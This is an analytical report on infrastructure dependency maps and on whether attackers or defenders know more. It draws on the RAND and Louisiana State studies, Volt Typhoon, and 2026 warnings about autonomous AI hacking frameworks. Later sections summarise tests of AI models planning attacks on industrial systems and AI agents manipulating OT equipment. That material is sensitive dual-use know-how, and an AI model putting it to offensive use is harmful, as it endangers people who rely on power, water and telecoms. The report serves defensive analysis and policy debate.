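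The researchers worked through a range of imagined attacks to see what an attacker would need to know. They also searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes, offices and initiatives that published geographic data. From these they picked 629 datasets that looked especially likely to contain sensitive information, and compared them with more than 300 sources outside the federal government.

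The RAND researchers judged a dataset useful if it could help someone choose and find a target or plan an attack on it. Fewer than 6% of the 629 datasets they examined, at most 37, were useful in this sense. Fewer than 1% were both useful and hard to replace from other sources. RAND's press release, *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004), puts that number at four and adds that the agencies had already withdrawn them. The researchers found no dataset that was critical, meaning that an attack could not go ahead without it. Because they had picked the datasets that looked most sensitive, useful datasets probably made up an even smaller share of all federal maps.

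The researchers explained that locations are easy to find from many sources or by going to look, whereas current details about the inside of a facility are scarce. Federal maps mostly contained locations. The researchers therefore proposed that an agency ask three things before withdrawing a dataset: whether it would help an attacker, whether the attacker could get the same information elsewhere, and what the public would lose. People who live beside a gas pipeline, for example, have good reasons to know it is there.

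These findings are reassuring about maps of locations but much less so about maps of dependencies. The researchers made an exception for data that reveals network weaknesses that are not obvious or widely known, and a good dependency map could well reveal such weaknesses. They also excluded new information that someone might create by combining sources, and wrote that their results did not rule out this danger.

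The study is also more than twenty years old and predates AI agents. RAND's staff took several months to find the federal sources. Software that can search thousands of websites and read the documents on them would need far less time, so the effort of searching protects this information much less than it did in 2004. No comparable public assessment seems to have replaced RAND's.

### When harmless facts add up

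According to the aggregation argument, which concerns the danger that RAND set aside, facts that are harmless individually can become sensitive when combined. Suppose the fictional town's power company publishes a list of the streets each substation serves, its water company's annual report mentions how long the company's generator can run, and a council document mentions the batteries at the telephone exchange. A patient reader could use these to draw part of a dependency map, even though no one has published one.

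This argument is serious because defenders build their own maps the same way. If a European supervisor can merge banks' registers to find a shared supplier, a thief who steals the merged file can find it too.

The argument is hard to turn into a workable rule, though. RAND's researchers could assess 629 datasets one at a time. Assessing every possible pair would have taken

629 × 628 / 2 = 197,506

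judgements, and every possible group of three would have taken about 41 million. No agency could do that. An official who takes the argument seriously may therefore decide to withhold anything that might conceivably contribute to a map, and almost any fact about infrastructure might. Withdrawing one dataset also achieves little if the same fact is available from several other places, as RAND found was often the case.

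The main reply to the aggregation argument is that secrecy also prevents well-meaning people from putting the facts together. Emergency planners, researchers and infrastructure operators are trying to assemble the same picture as the attacker, but they have to follow the rules. Texas electricity companies, for example, can't see data on critical gas facilities near them. A foreign intelligence service would keep trying where a town planner without a federal sponsor may give up.

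Restricted systems can also be breached. Hackers reportedly got into the servers of the Homeland Security Information Network in late May and early June 2026 (SC Media, *DHS investigating breach of intelligence sharing platform*, 2026). Federal, state and local officials use the network to share sensitive but unclassified information and to coordinate emergency responses. It was unclear how much the hackers took. The article does not mention infrastructure maps, and HIFLD Secure runs on a different DHS platform. But someone who breaks into a system like this can read material that a university researcher would have to apply to see.

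On balance, the aggregation argument is a good reason to protect a finished dependency map, because the map would save an attacker most of the work. It is a weak reason to withdraw the individual pieces of information the map combines. If those are already in archives and on other agencies' websites, withdrawing them mostly inconveniences people who would have used them responsibly.

### Germany after the Berlin power cut

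Germany had this debate in a hurry. On 3 January 2026, an attack on electricity cables in Berlin left almost 50,000 households and more than 2,000 businesses without power, and some of them did not get it back until the fifth day. (These figures come from Green members of parliament, whose questions the government answered in *Stärkung der kritischen Energieinfrastruktur* (2026).)

On 28 January, the governing coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats agreed on a paper, *Schutz Kritischer Infrastrukturen durch angemessene Transparenzregeln* (2026), or "protecting critical infrastructure through appropriate transparency rules". The coalition blamed left-wing extremists for the attack and argued that public information about infrastructure helps saboteurs and spies, whether domestic extremists or foreign powers. It acknowledged that transparency rules serve legitimate interests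 but said that protecting infrastructure should take priority.

The paper promised three main changes. The federal government and the states should review the geographic data they publish about critical infrastructure, and restrict it where this is sensible and necessary for public safety. A new law would change the default for selected infrastructure from publication to secrecy. Germany would also try to loosen the publication duties in EU law. The next day, Interior Minister Dobrindt told parliament that cutting transparency duties would increase protection (*Rede des Bundesministers des Innern, Alexander Dobrindt*, 2026). The Bundestag passed a resolution that also called for a more up-to-date approach to these duties.

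Critics replied that keeping maps secret would do little to stop people who can see the equipment for themselves, and that the debate distracted from making the network more resilient. They wanted the grid to keep running after the loss of any single component. An attacker who used a map to find a component would then gain much less from damaging it.

The coalition's strongest point is that the transparency rules were written for a more peaceful time and the threat has since changed. A government that expects sabotage by foreign states can reasonably be more cautious than one that worries mainly about planning disputes. The coalition also limited its proposal to selected infrastructure and called for weighing the interests involved. But it does not claim in the paper that the Berlin attackers used public maps, or consider whether they could have learned the same things by walking past the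 sites. RAND eliminated most of the useful datasets in its study by asking that question.

The two sides also agree on more than their argument about maps suggests. The coalition's paper calls for faster repairs, emergency supplies, and a better understanding of bottlenecks and dependencies in the supply chains for critical components. That understanding would be hard to gain if companies and researchers had less information, unless the government gave them a way to see the restricted parts.

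### What public maps leave out

Even before HIFLD Open closed, its full set of layers was mostly an inventory of assets, with hospitals as dots and power lines as lines, rather than a dependency map.

Public maps usually don't show which way a service flows, how heavily each part of the system is loaded, what backups customers have, or how much the equipment can carry before it shuts down, all of which matter in a failure. Operators know most of this, but much of it changes from hour to hour and some of it is legally protected.

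DHS has begun to work on the missing connections. A year after closing the public site, it demonstrated a toolkit called LINK to FEMA and CISA, according to *DHS S&T Unveils LINK Toolkit to Map Interconnected Local Infrastructure* (2026). The toolkit is meant to help emergency managers understand how their local infrastructure connects. Ron Langhelm, who manages the programme, said that in a wildfire it could quickly identify that a hospital had lost power while other facilities had not. To do this reliably, it would need data on which line serves the hospital, the kind of information the Texas mapping committee has found difficult to get.

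Suppose that the fictional town uses 90 megawatts of electricity, delivered over two power lines. A public map would show the lines but not their operating limits, which determine whether the town would keep its power if one line failed. If each line can carry 100 megawatts, either one can supply the whole town. If each can carry only 60, the loss of one overloads the other, which then shuts off automatically, and the town loses power.

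Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how far this problem could mislead researchers. Earlier studies had tried to assess the vulnerability of power grids from their connections alone, and some had reached opposite conclusions from similar data. One flaw is that such models often assume a failed component's load moves to its immediate neighbours. Electricity instead spreads over all available routes, so a failure can overload a line some distance away.

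The researchers simulated failures in 40 areas of the grid in the eastern United States and in a standard test network. For each failure, they calculated the network's loss of connectivity from how many generators each point could still reach. They then ran a second model that calculated where electricity would flow, switched off overloaded lines and totaled the unmet customer demand.

On average, the two approaches showed similar trends, but their results for individual failures often differed. In the 40 areas, the correlation between lost connectivity and blackout size was only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Many failures that barely affected connectivity caused very large blackouts. The results also differed on which kinds of failure were most dangerous, so a planner who relied on connections alone could spend money protecting the wrong things.

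The second model was also simplified. It used approximate equations and assumed that every line had the same kind of automatic switch, and Hines and colleagues did not check its predictions against real blackouts. But it is more believable because it included the physics that the connectivity measures ignored.

An attacker who has only a public map of the grid may draw the wrong conclusions from it, but so may a city planner or an academic. Hines and colleagues could detect such errors because they had data on how the grid was loaded, which researchers could request from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission as Critical Energy Infrastructure Information. Their data contained no real locations, so they could correct a mistake in the public literature without revealing where any substation was.

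## What attackers are known to have learned, and where defenders know more

Attackers can use public maps and also steal documents from operators. An attacker who combined the two might have a better dependency map than any defender. This is hard to check, because attackers keep their maps secret and governments classify much of what they learn about attackers. The public evidence is mainly two old exercises with open data, a few reports about intruders, and a series of warnings in autumn 2026 about attacks that use AI.

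### Two exercises with public data

In July 2003 the Washington Post wrote about Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University. According to *Dissertation Becomes Terrorist Treasure Map* (2003), a Military.com post that quotes the story, Gorman had mapped every business and industrial sector in the American economy and the fibre-optic network that connects them. His professor had called the dissertation "tedious and unimportant", but after the September 11 attacks, companies wanted to seize it and government officials wanted to suppress it. The newspaper agreed, at the university's insistence, not to print his results.

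According to *On the Map*, a later profile from George Mason University, none of Gorman's information was classified. He had compiled what was already public, so his case is an early real-world example of the aggregation argument. (The profile dates the affair to 2004, the year of his doctorate, but the newspaper story came out in 2003.)

The alarm suggests that the map was fairly good, since companies that owned cables could compare it with their own records and would have had less to worry about if it was bad. But there seems to be no published comparison, and people may have been frightened by the idea of such a map as much as by its contents. Even an accurate map that lays businesses over cables can show which cables run near a bank without showing which of them the bank uses.

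Some people argued at the time that publishing the critical points would force government and industry to protect them. Michael Vatis, the founding director of the government's National Infrastructure Protection Center, called it "a tricky balance", because there would be a dangerous gap between exposing a weakness and fixing it. George Mason University (2003) announced in August that a study of the country's internet infrastructure, sponsored by a project on protecting critical infrastructure, was extending Gorman's work. This helped defenders more than keeping the dissertation secret would have.

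*Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) quotes a captured al-Qaeda manual's estimate that at least 80% of information about an enemy is available from open sources. Brown and colleagues wrote that in their experience the share was often 100%, even for someone planning a devastating attack on infrastructure. They had run many red-team exercises at the Naval Postgraduate School, an American military university. In each one, they report, a team gathered open data on a real system and used it either to look for weaknesses or to plan a defence.

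RAND's researchers judged datasets one at a time, whereas the teams at the Naval Postgraduate School could combine anything they found. That may be why the teams' results seem to contradict the RAND study of two years earlier, which found little in federal maps that would help an attacker.

The remark is still weaker evidence than it sounds, because "often" is not a count and a team with enough information to plan an attack may still produce a plan that wouldn't work. For example, a team that had to estimate how much a power line can carry could write a complete plan and be wrong about what would happen. The exercises stopped at the planning stage, so nobody could find out. The same open data was also good enough for planning a defence, so it helped both sides.

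### What intruders have taken from operators

The best-documented theft of infrastructure information involves Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States says China's government sponsors. In February 2024 American agencies and their foreign partners described the group's activities in CISA's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. The agencies had helped operators respond to break-ins, and concluded from what they saw that the group was positioning itself on operators' office networks so that it could disrupt infrastructure during a major crisis or conflict with the United States.

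According to the advisory, the group took diagrams and documents about operational technology and kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. Documents like these can contain much of what public maps leave out, such as how equipment is connected and what it can handle. Someone with years of access could also notice changes to an operator's system that an old public map would not show.

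The advisory does not report that the group combined documents from different operators into a map of how those operators depend on one another. The group may have done so, but a single operator's files would not be enough, because they contain only what that operator knows. In the fictional town, an intruder at the water company could learn that the pumps need electricity and a data link, and that the generator runs for 24 hours. The files would contain nothing about the batteries at the telephone exchange, because the water manager has never known about them.

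More recent evidence comes from Dragos, which sells security software and services to industrial companies. *Launched*, the company's announcement of its 2026 annual report, describes a "fundamental shift" among intruders, from holding on to access in case they needed it to mapping control loops and learning how to manipulate physical processes. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* adds that the shift took place in 2025 and involved several state-aligned groups, which collected enough operational detail to interfere with physical equipment.

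A control loop consists of a sensor, a controller and the equipment that the controller adjusts. At the waterworks, for example, a gauge measures the level in a tank, and a controller starts a pump when the level gets too low. Anyone who understands the loop knows a real dependency, but only one within a single plant. Mapping control loops therefore reveals more about one operator's system, but not necessarily anything about neighbouring systems.

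SANS, a company that trains security staff, comes closer to saying that attackers are building dependency maps. Discussing Dragos's report, it warns that when intruders go unnoticed, "attackers quietly map dependencies in the background". It does not specify which dependencies, but the surrounding text is about how commands move through industrial systems, so SANS probably also means dependencies within a plant.

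Dragos has a commercial interest in these findings, since worried operators are more likely to buy its products. But it also has information from its customers' networks and its work on past incidents that few others have and outsiders can't check. Its account is consistent with the Volt Typhoon advisory, in which government agencies with no commercial interest also found intruders collecting documents about industrial equipment. It is reasonable to believe that some state-backed groups have studied particular plants closely. There is no public information on how many plants they have studied or how well they understood them.

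### Faster break-ins in autumn 2026

Volt Typhoon's work seems to have taken skilled people and a lot of patience. By autumn 2026, AI agents could do much of the work of breaking in. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that security testers had developed for red-teaming. A person sets a goal, and the software divides it into steps, carries them out and decides what to try next.

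The NCSC said none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new. The software is faster than a person, searches more thoroughly and costs little to run. It is also noisy on a network, which helps defenders notice it, although the NCSC warned that future versions might be quieter. The effects on victims ranged from outages to attackers taking over systems, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

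Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's annual review had given a calmer account of what was already happening. Software makers were fixing flaws at a record pace, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws at a correspondingly higher rate, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Both statements can be true, because attacks with AI could have risen markedly from a low starting point without keeping up with the number of newly discovered flaws, especially if the attackers were mostly using old ones.

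The earlier of two FBI warnings, from 13 November, concerned a tool called ARTEX and is reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Attackers had used the tool since at least August against organisations in many sectors, including energy and telecommunications. Some went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours. The FBI also said that the tool lets people with minimal technical expertise run complicated operations against many targets at once. The NCSC, by contrast, said that such tools offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The agencies may have had different people in mind, since a tool that adds little to what an expert can do may still help a beginner a great deal.

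On 5 December, in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), the FBI extended its warning to the whole class of tools. "Super Intelligence" is the bureau's label for the AI in these tools. According to Otto's *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (2026), CISA had published its own guidance a few days earlier, around when Swiss, Italian and German agencies issued similar alerts.

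CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents, some of them at critical infrastructure organisations. It gave no total and did not separate attempts from successful break-ins, as The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) points out. In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and supervised the software. The security company CrowdStrike traced one October campaign that targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine, a success rate of under 5%. That rate is good enough for attackers when each attempt takes so few resources.

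The public descriptions of these attacks contain very little about dependency maps. The FBI's December account covers how attackers get into an organisation's computers, but does not mention attackers working out which infrastructure systems depend on one another. Neither do Martin's and Johnson's accounts of the NCSC's warning. The FBI comes closest in its advice to defenders, which is to list their connections to partners, suppliers and outside software, and to prioritise weaknesses on a path to critical systems. An organisation that did this would have a small dependency map of its own computers.

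The lack of any mention is only weak evidence that attackers aren't making such maps. A victim's records may show that someone copied a file, but not what the thief did with it. An attacker would assemble a map on computers that the victims and the FBI can't see.

The warnings may still matter indirectly for mapping. If breaking in becomes easier, attackers can steal documents from more operators, including small ones that were not worth the effort before. Turning those documents into a correct map is a separate task, and researchers have only begun to test how well AI models do it.

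### Why an attacker may not need a better map

The case for the attacker is partly about how much each side needs to know. An attacker needs one usable path, while defenders have to protect many. Suppose an attacker has guessed at the dependencies in a fictional region, and each guess has an 80% chance of being right. If the attacker's plan relies on three of them, the chance that all three are right is

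0.8³ ≈ 51%

Now suppose the region has 100 dependencies and its defenders have a 99% chance of being right about each one. The chance that their map contains no errors at all is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

(Both calculations assume that errors are independent of one another, which they often won't be. An outdated document could be wrong about several dependencies at once.)

The defenders' map is far more accurate, with about one mistake in 100 entries where the attacker would make about 20. But the attacker is still more likely to have everything needed for one purpose than the defenders are to have a perfect map. People who say that attackers know more than defenders may mean that attackers have the easier job, which would be true even if every attacker's map were worse than every defender's.

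The comparison is also a little unfair to defenders, who rarely need a perfect map. An emergency manager whose map has 99 correct entries out of 100 will handle most outages well, and can limit the harm from the wrong entry with general precautions such as a spare generator.

Attackers also don't need anyone's permission. In the fictional town, the water company would have to ask the telecoms company about its batteries, and the telecoms company might refuse for fear of breaking a confidentiality rule. An intruder who had copied both companies' files could read them side by side and, at least in principle, see a connection that neither company had noticed. This is the most convincing part of the argument, because so much of the knowledge in Britain and Texas was missing for legal and commercial reasons that an intruder could ignore.

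Similar constraints affect the use of AI. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chismon began with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical ones. A water company that wanted an AI agent to read its suppliers' documents would have technical problems too, but it would first need the suppliers' lawyers to agree.

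Attackers' last advantage is that they can tolerate more mistakes. An attacker who fails at 191 out of 200 organisations loses some computing time, but if an error in the map leads a defender to disconnect a pumping station, the defender causes the harm the map was supposed to prevent.

This tolerance probably has limits when the aim is to disrupt physical infrastructure. A group that has spent five years gaining access could lose that access if a failed attempt reveals it, because the operator can then repair the weakness or change its system. The group therefore has good reason to want an accurate map, but it has few ways to check one, since it can't ask the engineers and any experiment might be noticed.

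### What only defenders can do

Governments can order companies to provide information, as Texas did with gas operators and the European Union with banks. An attacker could steal some of the same records but can't make a company write down information it has never recorded.

Defenders can also check an entry with whoever owns the infrastructure it describes. If the town's water manager suspects that the data link depends on the telephone exchange, she can ask the telecoms company. If she was 80% sure before, a truthful answer would make her almost certain. Texas electricity companies and gas operators can correct a wrong connection number on a form by checking with each other, which a thief who stole the form could not do.

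Live measurements are the third advantage, and probably the largest. Control room staff get continuous readings from their equipment, so they know whether a line is carrying 50 megawatts or 95. Engineers can interpret those readings and often know things that aren't written down, such as which pump needs a manual restart. They can also test a dependency by switching a system to its backup on a quiet night and seeing what else stops.

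However, defenders hold all these advantages as a group, and they seldom act together, as the closure of Heathrow showed. A power to demand data improves a map only when someone uses that power, and no one will check an entry with its owner unless they suspect it might be wrong.

The answer depends largely on which defender we mean. An intruder with files from all three of the town's companies might well understand how power affects water through telecoms better than the water manager does, but would almost certainly know less than the three companies' engineers could work out together in an afternoon.

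### Four kinds of knowledge

The comparison also depends on the kind of knowledge. The table sets out what public evidence suggests about each side.

| Knowledge | Attackers | Defenders | Who probably knows more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location: where equipment is | Much of it is public or visible from the road | Operators know their own sites, and officials hold restricted maps | Defenders, by a small margin |
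| Dependency: which system needs which | Intruders have studied individual plants; no public evidence of a map across several operators | Split among operators, regulators and governments; some official maps exist | Defenders together, but perhaps not any one of them |
| Operating limits: how much equipment can carry, and how long backups last | Intruders have taken technical documents; no public evidence of how complete or accurate they are | Operators know their own limits and often not their suppliers' | Defenders |
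| Current state: what is running, loaded or under repair now | Possible to observe while inside a network; no public evidence of a live view across several operators | Control rooms measure it continuously, each for its own system | Defenders, by a wide margin |

Secrecy about location protects defenders least, because equipment rarely moves and anyone can see much of it. Defenders' records also contain errors, such as the closed facilities that CISA staff found on the national list. Still, an operator will normally know about a buried cable or an unmarked building that an outsider would miss.

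The row on dependency is the most uncertain. To fill it in, someone would need to compare a red team's map, built from public data, with the operators' own records, count the errors in each, and see which dependencies only one side had found. No such comparison for dependencies between operators appears to be public. Brown and colleagues showed that teams could plan with open data, and Gorman showed that one student could alarm an industry with it, but neither result has a public error rate. Governments may have run the comparison in secret. They would have good reasons to classify the details, but they could publish an overall error rate without identifying any site.

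Operating limits are harder to learn from outside, which is why the thefts of technical documents are worrying. But a stolen document only gives the limits at the time it was written. If the town's telecoms company had since replaced its eight-hour batteries with two-hour ones, an intruder with last year's file would be wrong about when the data link fails. The water manager wouldn't know about the change either, unless the telecoms company told her.

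Information about a system's current state goes out of date fastest. A power line with spare capacity at noon may be close to its limit by 6 p.m., and a backup is useless while it is dismantled in a workshop. An intruder inside one control room might see the same readings as the staff, but only for that operator and only until someone notices. Britain's NESO monitors the whole national electricity system, which no outsider is publicly known to have done.

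## How well AI models recover dependencies

Anyone with the right documents, whether an engineer or an intruder, still has to turn them into a map of dependencies. AI models read much faster than people, but how much they help depends largely on how many real dependencies they find and how many they invent. Nurjahan and colleagues, four researchers at Louisiana State University, published the closest public test of this in September 2026.

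### A test for defenders

The Louisiana team wanted to help analysts who assess risks at infrastructure sites. These analysts have to gather facts from engineering reports, equipment lists, operating procedures and interviews, which often use different names for the same thing. A language model can gather these facts, but it may skip a component, reverse a dependency or propose one that the documents don't support. A single wrong arrow on a dependency map can change which components appear connected.

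The team's software therefore keeps apart several questions that a model would settle all at once if someone simply asked it to draw a map. For every dependency that a model proposes, the software records:

- Evidence: whether the passage that the model cites supports the dependency, and in which direction.
- Identity: which two components the names refer to. "The main pump" and "pump 2" may or may not be the same machine.
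- Agreement: how many models proposed it.
- Human review: whether an analyst accepted it.

A dependency can pass one check and fail another. Suppose that a manual for the fictional town's waterworks has a sentence about the controller restarting the pump. The sentence is good evidence of a dependency, but if the waterworks has three pumps, nobody can draw the arrow without knowing which one is meant. The software leaves such cases to the analyst instead of guessing. It also doesn't decide by majority vote among the models, because three models' agreement about one sentence is still only one sentence of evidence, and a dependency found by only one model may be real.

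The researchers used one document for each of nine projects in natural gas, water and wastewater, and electricity distribution. Three of the documents described made-up companies. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, read the documents independently. The researchers also read them and drew up a reference list of 284 entities (such as pumps and controllers) and 102 dependencies, leaving out anything the text did not clearly support.

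The test used only one document per project, so it could not measure how well the software combines sources, which is a large part of its purpose. The results also provide little evidence about dependencies between companies, such as the fictional town's link between the telephone exchange and the pumps, because every dependency had to lie within one project.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a model's proposals that are correct. Recall is the share of the true dependencies that the model found.

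precision = correct proposals / all proposals

recall = correct proposals / all true dependencies

The fictional town has three dependencies among its power, telecoms and water companies. If a model proposes five arrows and two are correct, its precision is 2/5 = 40% and its recall is 2/3 ≈ 67%. It could reach a recall of 100% by proposing all six possible arrows, but its precision would be only 50%. A model that proposed only one arrow and got it right would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 33%.

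Real models can also do well on one measure and badly on the other. In *From Textual Requirements to Microservice Architectures* (2026), a language model read written software requirements and worked out which parts of the software would have to communicate. It found 84% to 95% of the true links, depending on its instructions, but only 48% to 72% of the links it proposed were real.

Whether precision or recall matters more depends on who will use the map. A planner can remove a false arrow by phoning the engineer who runs the equipment, but nothing prompts her to phone about a missing one, so she will usually prefer high recall. An intruder can't check with the engineer and so has more reason to care about precision. The planner still needs some precision, because at 1% she would have to make about a hundred calls for every real dependency.

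### From 3,215 proposals to one match

The Louisiana models proposed thousands of dependencies, and most of them dropped out along the way.

| Step | Dependencies left |
|---|---|
| The three models propose a dependency | 3,215 |
| The software judges that the text supports it | 1,504 |
| The software matches both ends to known components | 403 |
| The dependency survives further checks and the merging of duplicates | 221 |
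| It fully matches one in the human reference | 1 |

The models proposed 5,269 entities, and the software found support in the text for all but seven. The models did worse on dependencies: the software judged 477 of the 3,215 they proposed to be unsupported and another 1,234 to be ambiguous. Only 59 clearly ran in the wrong direction. Much more often, it was unclear from the text which way the dependency ran, or whether there was one.

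The next big loss came from trying to identify what was at each end of a dependency. Two of the 1,504 supported dependencies had conflicts that kept them out of this matching step. Of the rest, the software matched both ends automatically for 403, set 576 aside for a person to decide, and failed to resolve 523. It then checked whether each relationship was of a kind that belongs on a dependency map, which left 231, and merging duplicates reduced these to 221.

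Only six of the 221 dependencies came from more than one model, compared with about a fifth of the entities. If Nurjahan and colleagues had required a majority of models to agree, they would have discarded nearly all the dependencies. But they note that a dependency kept without a majority is not necessarily correct.

The comparison with the human reference gave these scores:

| What had to match | Precision | Recall |
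|---|---|---|
| The identity of an entity | 7.32% | 69.37% |
| Both ends of a dependency, in the right direction | 1.86% | 3.92% |
| Both ends, the direction and the relationship | 0.46% | 0.98% |

The relationship is the specific connection, such as "controls" or "supplies power to". The models found 197 of the 284 entities, linked four of the 102 pairs in the right direction and got one dependency completely right.

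Missing entities explain only part of the gap. If the models had a 69% chance of finding each entity, and finding one had no bearing on finding another, they would have found both ends of

0.69² ≈ 48%

of the reference dependencies. That is about 49 of the 102, and the models correctly linked only four.

Most of the arrows the models proposed joined entities that were not on the reference list. Removing duplicates left 215 different pairs to compare with the reference. In 150 of them, neither end matched an entity on the list, and in 45 only one end did. Of the remaining 20 pairs, four were correct, two were backwards and 14 joined entities that the reference did not join.

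### Reasons for the low score

A recall of 0.98% makes language models look almost useless for this work, but the test was hard on them in several ways.

The scoring required an entity's name to match the reference name or a listed alias, apart from differences in capitalization and extra spaces. For example, "waste water treatment plant" did not match "wastewater treatment plant". The researchers found 91 such trivial mismatches, less than 4% of all unmatched entities.

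The level of detail mattered more. The unmatched entities included 686 controllers, connection units and operator screens, while the reference contained only 38 such items. A model that correctly reported which controller runs a pump would get no credit if the reference listed only the control system and the pumping station.

The reference was also conservative, listing only the 102 dependencies with clear support in the text, so a proposal that didn't match it could still be true. This could explain low precision, but it does little to explain low recall, because a careful reader should have found most of the 102.

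A better explanation for the low recall is that the software held back 1,099 supported dependencies because it could not match both ends automatically, so they were never scored. An analyst could probably recover some of them, but how many is unknown because Nurjahan and colleagues left measuring the effect of human review to future work. They also did not compare their software with asking one model for a map, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from the models and how much from the checks.

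The models were also small, with between 4 and 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The team ran them locally so that sensitive documents could stay with the operator. That is sensible for a defensive tool, but the results don't show how well the strongest models would do.

*BizSage* (2026), which describes another system that builds graphs from documents, gives a hint of the difference. It compared three models on 50 sections of business research papers that researchers had annotated by hand. GPT-5.5 beat the older GPT-4o by 5.2 percentage points on entities and 6.2 on relations. The researchers considered an 8-billion-parameter model too unstable for building a large graph, because its mistakes multiplied as the software merged its results. That model belongs to the same family as the smallest one in the Louisiana test and is twice its size.

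The Louisiana result therefore shows how three small models performed under a very cautious procedure. It does not set an upper limit on what frontier models, the most capable ones, could recover from the same documents.

### Tests with stronger models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Louisiana test with frontier models. Newer tests use stronger models, but on diagrams and source code, where the connections are easier to see.

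Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knossos and Ariadne*, tested how well models could turn a whole diagram into a list of its items and the connections between them. They used 1,200 computer-generated diagrams of six kinds, including food webs, circuits and route maps. Their scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model that proposed five arrows for the fictional town would score 50%. A high score requires both measures to be high. Here are the results for two strong commercial models and a small open-weight one.

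| Model | F1 for items | F1 for connections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 96.8% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (8 billion parameters) | 95.2% | 46.1% |

The small model found items almost as well as the others but was far worse at finding connections. Someone who tested only whether a model could list the equipment in a diagram would therefore badly overestimate how well it could map the dependencies.

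Even GPT-5.6's score for connections fell from 94.4% on simple diagrams to 76.8% on difficult ones, which tend to have more connections and more crossing lines. On a separate set of real diagrams, the model scored 80.3% for one style and 68.7% for another.

Results like these go out of date quickly. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 41.2% for connections on the computer-generated diagrams, about half of GPT-5.6's score.

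Source code is more explicit than a diagram because a programmer has to write out the name of every function (a named block of code) that another function uses. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) reports that a language model identified *all* the dependencies of 93.22% of the functions checked by hand. The mistakes tended to occur in functions that were very long or had more than ten dependencies.

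However, the model only had to find what each function uses, and those names appear in the function's own text. Finding everything that uses a given function is much harder. The same is probably true of infrastructure documents, since a waterworks' manual is more likely to describe what the waterworks needs than what its customers do with the water.

Utility documents are less explicit about dependencies than code or diagrams. They mostly describe equipment in prose and omit some dependencies. A stronger model should recover more dependencies from the same report, but it can only guess at those nobody has written down.

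### Planning with the map in hand

An October 2026 study by the security company Frenos seems at first to contradict the Louisiana result. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos tested 10 AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems. The tests included 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan. Three models succeeded in about 90% of their attempts, while three that the researchers considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% and the best American one in 5.2%.

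But Frenos measured how well models use a map. It gave them information about their potential targets and asked them to put together the steps towards a given objective. In the Louisiana study, Nurjahan and colleagues measured how well models recover a map, by having them work out from a document which components depended on which.

Given a table of the fictional town's dependencies and backups, a model needs little more than arithmetic to work out how a long power cut will affect the waterworks. To produce that table, the model would have to find the dependencies in three companies' files, identify when two names refer to the same site, and get the direction of each dependency right.

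A high score on one task can therefore coexist with a low score on the other, and someone without a map needs both abilities. Suppose that a model succeeds 90% of the time with a correct map but recovers the relevant part of the map correctly only 10% of the time. If a wrong map never works, it will succeed in

0.9 × 0.1 = 9%

of cases. (The 10% is invented, because no public test has measured it for frontier models and real infrastructure.) A model that already plans well would gain much more from better map recovery than from better planning.

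Frenos's figures are alarming because some people do have maps, and an intruder who has stolen an operator's documents starts with part of one. But the figures are hard to interpret because Frenos has not named the models. The wide spread among the models it considered strong could reflect differences in ability or refusals by some models to help, and outsiders can't check either explanation. A plan that succeeds in a test may also fail against a real system. However, Harry Thomas, Frenos's co-founder, said the researchers had used a relatively simple setup, so the figures may understate what the models can do.

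Thomas also expects AI to help intruders map industrial systems quietly once they are inside, because it can work slowly for as long as it needs to. The attempts at complete plans did not test this prediction. Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios on unfamiliar industrial systems, in an isolated laboratory run by the consulting firm Booz Allen. An agent with live access can evidently do a lot without being given a complete map. But meeting an objective doesn't require learning the whole system, so the result doesn't measure how good a map the agent could draw.

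Defenders also benefit from having a ready-made map. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, used 139 maintenance tasks based on cooling equipment at a data centre. GPT-4 completed about 65% of them when it had to search through separate files, and 82% to 83% when it could query the same records in a ready-made graph. Many of the failures with separate files came from miscounting events across them or making up equipment.

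Mandarapu and Kunkunuru work for the company behind the graph database they used, so they had an interest in this result. For these 139 tasks, their graph connected each machine to its sensors and maintenance history but did not record which machines depended on one another, so it was not quite a dependency map. They added those dependencies for other tests. The result is still good evidence that the same model can do better when someone has organised the records for it.

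### Who has the better documents

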